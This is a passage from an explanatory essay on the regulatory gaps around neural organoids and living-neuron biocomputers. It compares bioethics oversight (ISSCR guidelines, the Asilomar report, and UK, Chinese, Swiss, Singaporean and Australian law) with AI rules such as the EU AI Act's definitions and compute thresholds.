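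A stem cell research oversight committee is more likely to take an interest. Universities began setting up these committees about 20 years ago for a narrower purpose, and some committees now review all work on neural organoids. In The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?*, Kate MacDuffie of the University of Washington says that many of these committees lack resources and that some institutions doing stem cell research no longer have one. Policies also vary between universities, so a project that needs approval at one might start without it at another.

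Hank Greely says, "There's no regulatory setup that's looking at the organoids as organoids," in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* (Prabhune, 2025).

These committees also see only the proposals that researchers send them. According to the Asilomar Conference's report, there is no central record of how much neural organoid research is under way. A committee that approved 20-minute training sessions might never learn that other laboratories had moved on to sessions lasting months.

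Britain has a similar gap for a different reason. The Human Tissue Act 2004 covers a donor's skin sample but excludes material that a laboratory creates outside the body, so the regulator's authority ends when the skin cells become a stem cell line. If the line comes from an embryo, a steering committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank approves each project using it, although the Nuffield Council's *Neural Organoids* notes that compliance is voluntary. Near-identical neurons can therefore get different oversight depending on whether the original cells came from skin or an embryo.

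### When a company does the same experiment

Much of bioethics oversight depends on public funding. American rules on human subjects mainly bind institutions that receive federal research funds and companies that test medical products. A company that trains neurons at its own expense, using a stem cell line made from an adult's skin, would usually not need any committee's approval. The Nuffield Council warns that a growing share of neural organoid research takes place in private firms, which may have no established ethics review.

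Remote access widens the gap. FinalSpark's customers don't have to disclose what they plan to do with the organoids they rent. A university scientist who rents one receives data but no cells, so her university's committee may never hear about the experiment. When Cortical Labs sells a CL1 outright, the buyer grows the neurons, and the company may know even less about how they are used.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. A cell bank can attach conditions to the lines it supplies, and the Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse overseas projects that would be unlawful or fall below accepted ethical standards in Britain. But banks rely largely on what applicants tell them. Journals can ask for proof of ethics review and funders can set conditions, but none of these requirements reach a company that makes its own cell line, funds its own work and doesn't publish.

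### The stem cell society's guidelines

The most widely used guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. They are voluntary, though many universities, funders and journals follow them.

The guidelines sort research by how much oversight it needs. According to BioNews' *Event Review ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group summary of findings and recommendations*, research in the lowest category, 1A, is exempt from specialised ethics oversight. Researchers have to report work in the next category, 1B, to the oversight body, but it does not normally need a full review. Higher categories cover research that needs approval and research that nobody should do.

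The guidelines place most organoid research in a dish, including research on neural organoids, in category 1A. Their stated reason, quoted in Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, is that biologists have so far found no sign that these organoids are conscious or feel pain. The guidelines say researchers should be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or are joined together, but they do not give a size, age or pattern of activity at which a project would leave category 1A. Growing a flat culture from an existing stem cell line is also exempt because it is routine laboratory work.

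The Asilomar report describes ISSCR's rule for organoids as a duty to report, but that duty applies to category 1B. A university that follows the guidelines exactly may therefore have no list of its organoid projects. ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* does encourage researchers to consult the oversight committee about whether their work is exempt.

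The society revised its guidelines in August 2025, but only the sections on embryo models changed (ISSCR, 2025). The passage on organoids therefore dates from 2021, before Cortical Labs published its Pong results and before the term "organoid intelligence" was coined. It still describes present tissue fairly, but the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring without a validated test.

The US National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) concluded that organoids were extremely unlikely to have awareness, emotion or pain in the foreseeable future, and that they had no more moral standing than other human neural tissue in a dish. It recommended that scientists revisit the question as organoids became more complex. The Academies write such reports only when someone commissions and pays for them, so there may never be a follow-up.

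### The *Science* paper and the Asilomar meeting

In November 2025, seventeen researchers, including Sergiu Pașca and Hank Greely, called for a continuing international process to monitor and guide human neural organoid research (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2025, *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid*). The process would collect information about the research, encourage discussion among scientists and the public, and offer guidance when needed. An existing or new organisation could run it.

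That month Pașca and Greely brought more than 70 scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, journalists and others to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The conference's report came out in September 2026.

Participants agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate problems. They wanted oversight to be international and flexible, with little paperwork. In *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, Collins reports a broad feeling that "bright lines" or bans would put medical benefits at risk while the science is moving so fast.

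The working groups did not decide who should do the monitoring, who should pay for it or who the body should answer to. Most preferred guidance to binding rules. They suggested that journals, funders and professional societies could encourage compliance, but did not work out the details.

Participants also proposed "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would make an ethical review mandatory. The report gives no figures for these triggers, but it suggests signs that scientists could track, including sustained rhythmic activity, responsive behaviour and evidence that the tissue represents its own internal states. Scientists could also compare organoids with simple animals that seem to be sentient.

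These signs would need to be defined carefully. The cultures that played Pong already respond to stimulation, and flat cultures of rat neurons produce slow, regular bursts. If either sign alone were enough, almost every biological computer would need a review, while a large but quiet assembloid might not. Requiring several signs would work better, but someone would still have to choose which ones.

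The proposed next step is a two- to three-year project to draft guidelines on animals that receive human tissue, donor consent, possible weapons uses, communication and the move to medical treatments. The project would not cover the welfare of the organoids themselves. The report leaves the thresholds for morally relevant capacities to a parallel academic discussion, which the drafting should not normally wait for. Starting with animals makes sense because they can certainly suffer, but the first international guidelines may then have no threshold that applies to a trained dish of neurons.

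The report mostly raises questions about biocomputing. What moral status would an organoid have if it became sophisticated through working with AI, and what status would the hybrid as a whole have? How should people think about creating and destroying neural tissue just to compute with it? The report describes these questions as largely theoretical because the work is at an early stage, but it calls for oversight that anticipates new uses.

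That is reasonable for the question of moral status. But companies were already creating and discarding neural tissue for computing when the participants met, and Cortical Labs had opened its 120-unit site in Melbourne by the time the report appeared. The report's recommendation to bring in more people from industry would help.

Some participants want firmer rules than others. John Evans, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, told The Transmitter that he favours "soft regulation", under which a scientist who broke the guidelines would face questions from colleagues but no legal trouble. Guo-li Ming, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also wants flexibility but thinks it equally important to limit research that aims to create organoids with consciousness-like states or pain. Disapproval from colleagues may work well in a university department, but a company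 has less reason to fear it, especially if its customers are engineers.

### Rules in the countries where the systems run

Rules on human tissue in Australia, Singapore and Switzerland focus mainly on where the tissue comes from and who could be identified from it.

In Australia, where Cortical Labs is based, human research ethics committees review research that uses people's tissue. The rules cover how scientists obtain and handle the tissue but set no limits based on an organoid's moral status. In December 2025, the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws to govern AI and dropped its plan for mandatory safeguards.

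Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act covers research with identifiable human tissue. It places special restrictions on putting human stem cells or neurons into a living animal's brain, but not on putting them into a computer. The country's general AI frameworks are voluntary. DayOne and Cortical Labs have said their planned expansion there needs regulatory approval, so officials may have to decide which rules apply.

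In Switzerland, where FinalSpark is based, the Human Research Act covers research into disease and into the structure and function of the human body, but excludes anonymised tissue. An experiment that uses an anonymous donor's neurons purely for computing could fall outside the law on both grounds. Switzerland has no general AI law, though its government planned to publish a draft for consultation by the end of 2026.

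A national ethics subcommittee in China wrote guidelines for research on human organoids, which the science ministry released on 29 April 2025 (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology*). The Nuffield Council believes these were the first ethics guidelines anywhere to focus specifically on organoids. They call for specialist ethics committees and for several methods of monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity and cross-checks with other biological markers.

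The Chinese guidelines do not include numerical thresholds, so a laboratory may have to look for signs of consciousness without knowing at what reading it should stop.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that China's Civil Code bans the sale of human cells in any form. Chinese lawyers would need to determine whether this covers neurons grown from a reprogrammed skin cell, but the ban could affect companies that want to sell computers with the cells already inside. Renting out access might avoid the problem, because the customer never owns the cells.

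In May 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended that British regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientists draft guidance together. The British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026) reported in July that a meeting had agreed to set up an alliance to do this. The guidance should identify features that may indicate developing sentience. Finding one would prompt closer ethical scrutiny but would not necessarily stop the research.

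### Whether the EU AI Act covers living neurons

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law that might apply to computers made from living neurons. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and may adapt after people start using it. The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment.

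A culture of neurons that plays Pong seems to fit most of the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. It receives input, moves the paddle without a person choosing each move, and adapts. It is less clear whether living tissue can be "machine-based", as the definition requires. Guidelines published by the European Commission in February 2025 say that biological or organic systems qualify as long as they provide computational capacity. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's highest court could disagree.

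It is less clear whether the culture "infers" anything. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Nobody wrote the rule that turns pulses into spikes, which favours including the culture, but a culture that had learned nothing might only be passing on a signal. The question hardly matters for the Doom player or the Braille reader, because both contain ordinary machine-learning software and would probably count as AI systems even without the neurons.

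The EU AI Act's obligations depend mostly on what people use an AI system for, and few apply just because something is an AI system. Sorting job applicants and controlling safety in some kinds of machinery are high-risk uses, but playing a video game is not. Cortical Labs has named fraud detection as an area to explore, but the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud. The Act also exempts systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research, which probably covers much of what customers now do with rented neurons.

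If a company put neurons to a high-risk use, it would have to keep logs, let people oversee and stop the system, and show that the system performs consistently throughout its life. Consistency would be very hard to show because cultures drift quickly and their replacements differ so much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028.

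The Act also applies to foreign companies if they put a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. It could therefore cover a Swiss or Australian firm that rented out neurons for a commercial task in Germany, even if the firm's own country had no AI law.

But the Act would not protect the neurons even if it covered every biological computer, because its purpose is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company could comply fully and still give a culture four seconds of noise after every mistake.

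### Counting computation when the learner is tissue

Some AI rules depend on how much computation went into training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations with numbers in the form computers use for decimals). California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

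Neurons do no floating-point arithmetic, so training a culture adds nothing to a count of floating-point operations. In a hybrid system, only the software's calculations count. A developer could report less computation by moving more of the learning into the tissue, though with present cultures the reduction would be trivial.

Someone might try to convert neural activity into an equivalent number of operations. The founders of organoid intelligence put the human brain at about 10¹⁸ operations a second. If a culture of 200,000 neurons did its share of that, it would perform

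10¹⁸ × 200,000 / 86,000,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹² operations a second

Over a six-month life, this comes to about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/270,000 of the EU threshold for systemic risk. Even 1,000 cultures together would reach only about 1/270 of it. At the same rate per neuron, a whole human brain would pass the threshold in 116 days. If the brain's true rate were a thousand times lower, it would take more than 300 years.

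The conversion is therefore too uncertain to use in a law. It would also be a poor measure of capability, since a neuron firing at random may be as active as one that has learned something. For software, developers can use computation as a rough guide to capability because they have trained many models at different scales and compared the results. Nobody has comparable data for neurons. In Zhou's grid task, cultures that made the same number of moves got better or worse depending on the details of the pulses.

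The EU Commission can also classify a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. These criteria would suit a powerful biological system better, if anyone ever builds one, but no present culture is close to being general-purpose. Neither approach assesses whether a system can feel.

### Welfare assessments by AI developers

A few AI developers have started to consider their models' welfare, though no law requires it. In May 2025 Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4 along with the model's safety test results. The company examined which tasks the model preferred, which it avoided, and what it wrote in different situations. The model showed a consistent aversion to harmful tasks. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain whether the model had any moral status.

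The company later let some models end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists.

Most measures for protecting AI models would not work for neural tissue. A culture has no file to preserve and cannot describe its experiences, if it has any. Researchers could also easily design a task that makes it appear to have a preference. A model can describe feelings, but this is weak evidence that it has them because it learned to write from people who do. Neural tissue did not learn from human writing, and its resemblance to a brain is a reason for concern that does not apply to software.

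AI governance offers a useful precedent, since it shows that a developer can publish an assessment before anyone has settled whether its product can feel. A company that sells access to neurons could likewise describe the types of tissue it uses, how strongly and for how long customers may stimulate it, which tests the company has run and what happens to the cells afterwards. The main weakness would be the same as for AI, because the company would choose the tests, interpret the results and be free to stop the assessments whenever they became inconvenient.

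### The two systems side by side

| | Bioethics oversight | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Human participants, identifiable tissue, live animals or certain stem cell experiments | What people use the system for, or how much computation its training took |
| When it happens | Before the experiment, with some later checks | Mainly before a product reaches the market, then during use |
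| Whose interests it protects | Participants, donors and animals | Users and other people the system affects |
| Who enforces it | Research institutions, funders and journals, with regulators for animals and some tissue | Government regulators, who in the EU can impose large fines |
| How it reaches firms | Through public grants, contracts with cell banks and publication, or not at all | Directly, when they supply the market |
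| A culture of human neurons playing a game | Usually exempt, or nobody reviews it | Probably an AI system in the EU, but with few duties |

A company could be subject to both bioethics oversight and AI governance and still not have to explain its training signals to anyone. An ethics committee might regard the game the neurons play as engineering, while an AI regulator might regard the neurons as a component.

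### The case for extending each system

Stem cell committees would be the natural place to review the tissue because their members know how it grows and can question an experiment before it begins. MacDuffie would rather strengthen these committees than create a new system, by giving them more money, a way to share experience, and help turning the stem cell society's guidelines into practical criteria. Karola Kreitmair, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggests adding four to six regional groups across the United States to advise local committees on difficult projects.

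A modest change to the guidelines would move the closed-loop training of human neural tissue from category 1A to 1B. Laboratories would have to report the training but could normally go ahead without a full review. The report could state which brain regions the tissue resembles, how long the training lasts and what feedback follows an error. Full review would depend on signs such as working connections between thalamus and cortex, or a functioning brainstem.

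Companies are hard to oversee because bioethics guidelines can't compel them to report anything. Drug companies already pay independent boards to review trials, and a neural computing company could do the same. Without a legal duty, though, probably only the most careful companies would volunteer.

AI law covers firms better than bioethics oversight does, and it already deals with one problem that biological computers share with software, the harm that unreliable systems can cause. A court or hospital would need the same protection from errors whether it relied on living neurons or a program. The EU would need little new law to provide this if the Commission's reading of "machine-based" is right. Countries without an AI law would have to rely on their ordinary rules for medical devices, machinery and consumer products.

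Extending AI law to protect the tissue would be a much bigger step. Lawmakers would have to add the system's interests to a law designed to protect people from it. They would also need inspectors who understood cell culture. If the concern is that neurons might suffer, a closer model is animal research law, on which Birch would base the review.

### The case for waiting

The Nuffield Council argues that legislation on neural organoids would be premature and disproportionate because today's organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. Laws are slow to pass and hard to change, so a law written for these organoids might not fit later kinds. Germany's national academy of sciences likewise considers research on organoids in a dish adequately regulated, though it wants scientists to keep monitoring the field.

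Waiting also has a precedent in animal welfare. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient, and lawmakers could similarly extend protection to some kinds of neural tissue if the evidence became strong enough. Emily Jackson, who chaired the Nuffield working group, warns in BioNews' *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* that law reform is usually slow while science can change quickly. She wants the government to prepare options in advance, and welcomes its plan to rethink the governance of new biotechnologies through a Regulating for Growth Bill.

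This is a good argument against a special law for today's cultures, but it depends on someone noticing when the situation changes. The Nuffield Council found no system for monitoring neural organoid research in Britain. It wants research institutions to log all their projects and proposes talks on how to collect this information nationally. Keeping such records would cost far less than reviewing every experiment.

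Companies would be easy to include in such a register. Every pulse a customer sends on FinalSpark's platform or the Cortical Cloud passes through the company's software, so the company could report totals without revealing the customer's research. Wording the register's scope may be harder. A register of "neural organoids" would leave out the flat cultures of human neurons in a CL1, even though a company already trains such cultures on games and sells them in its devices.
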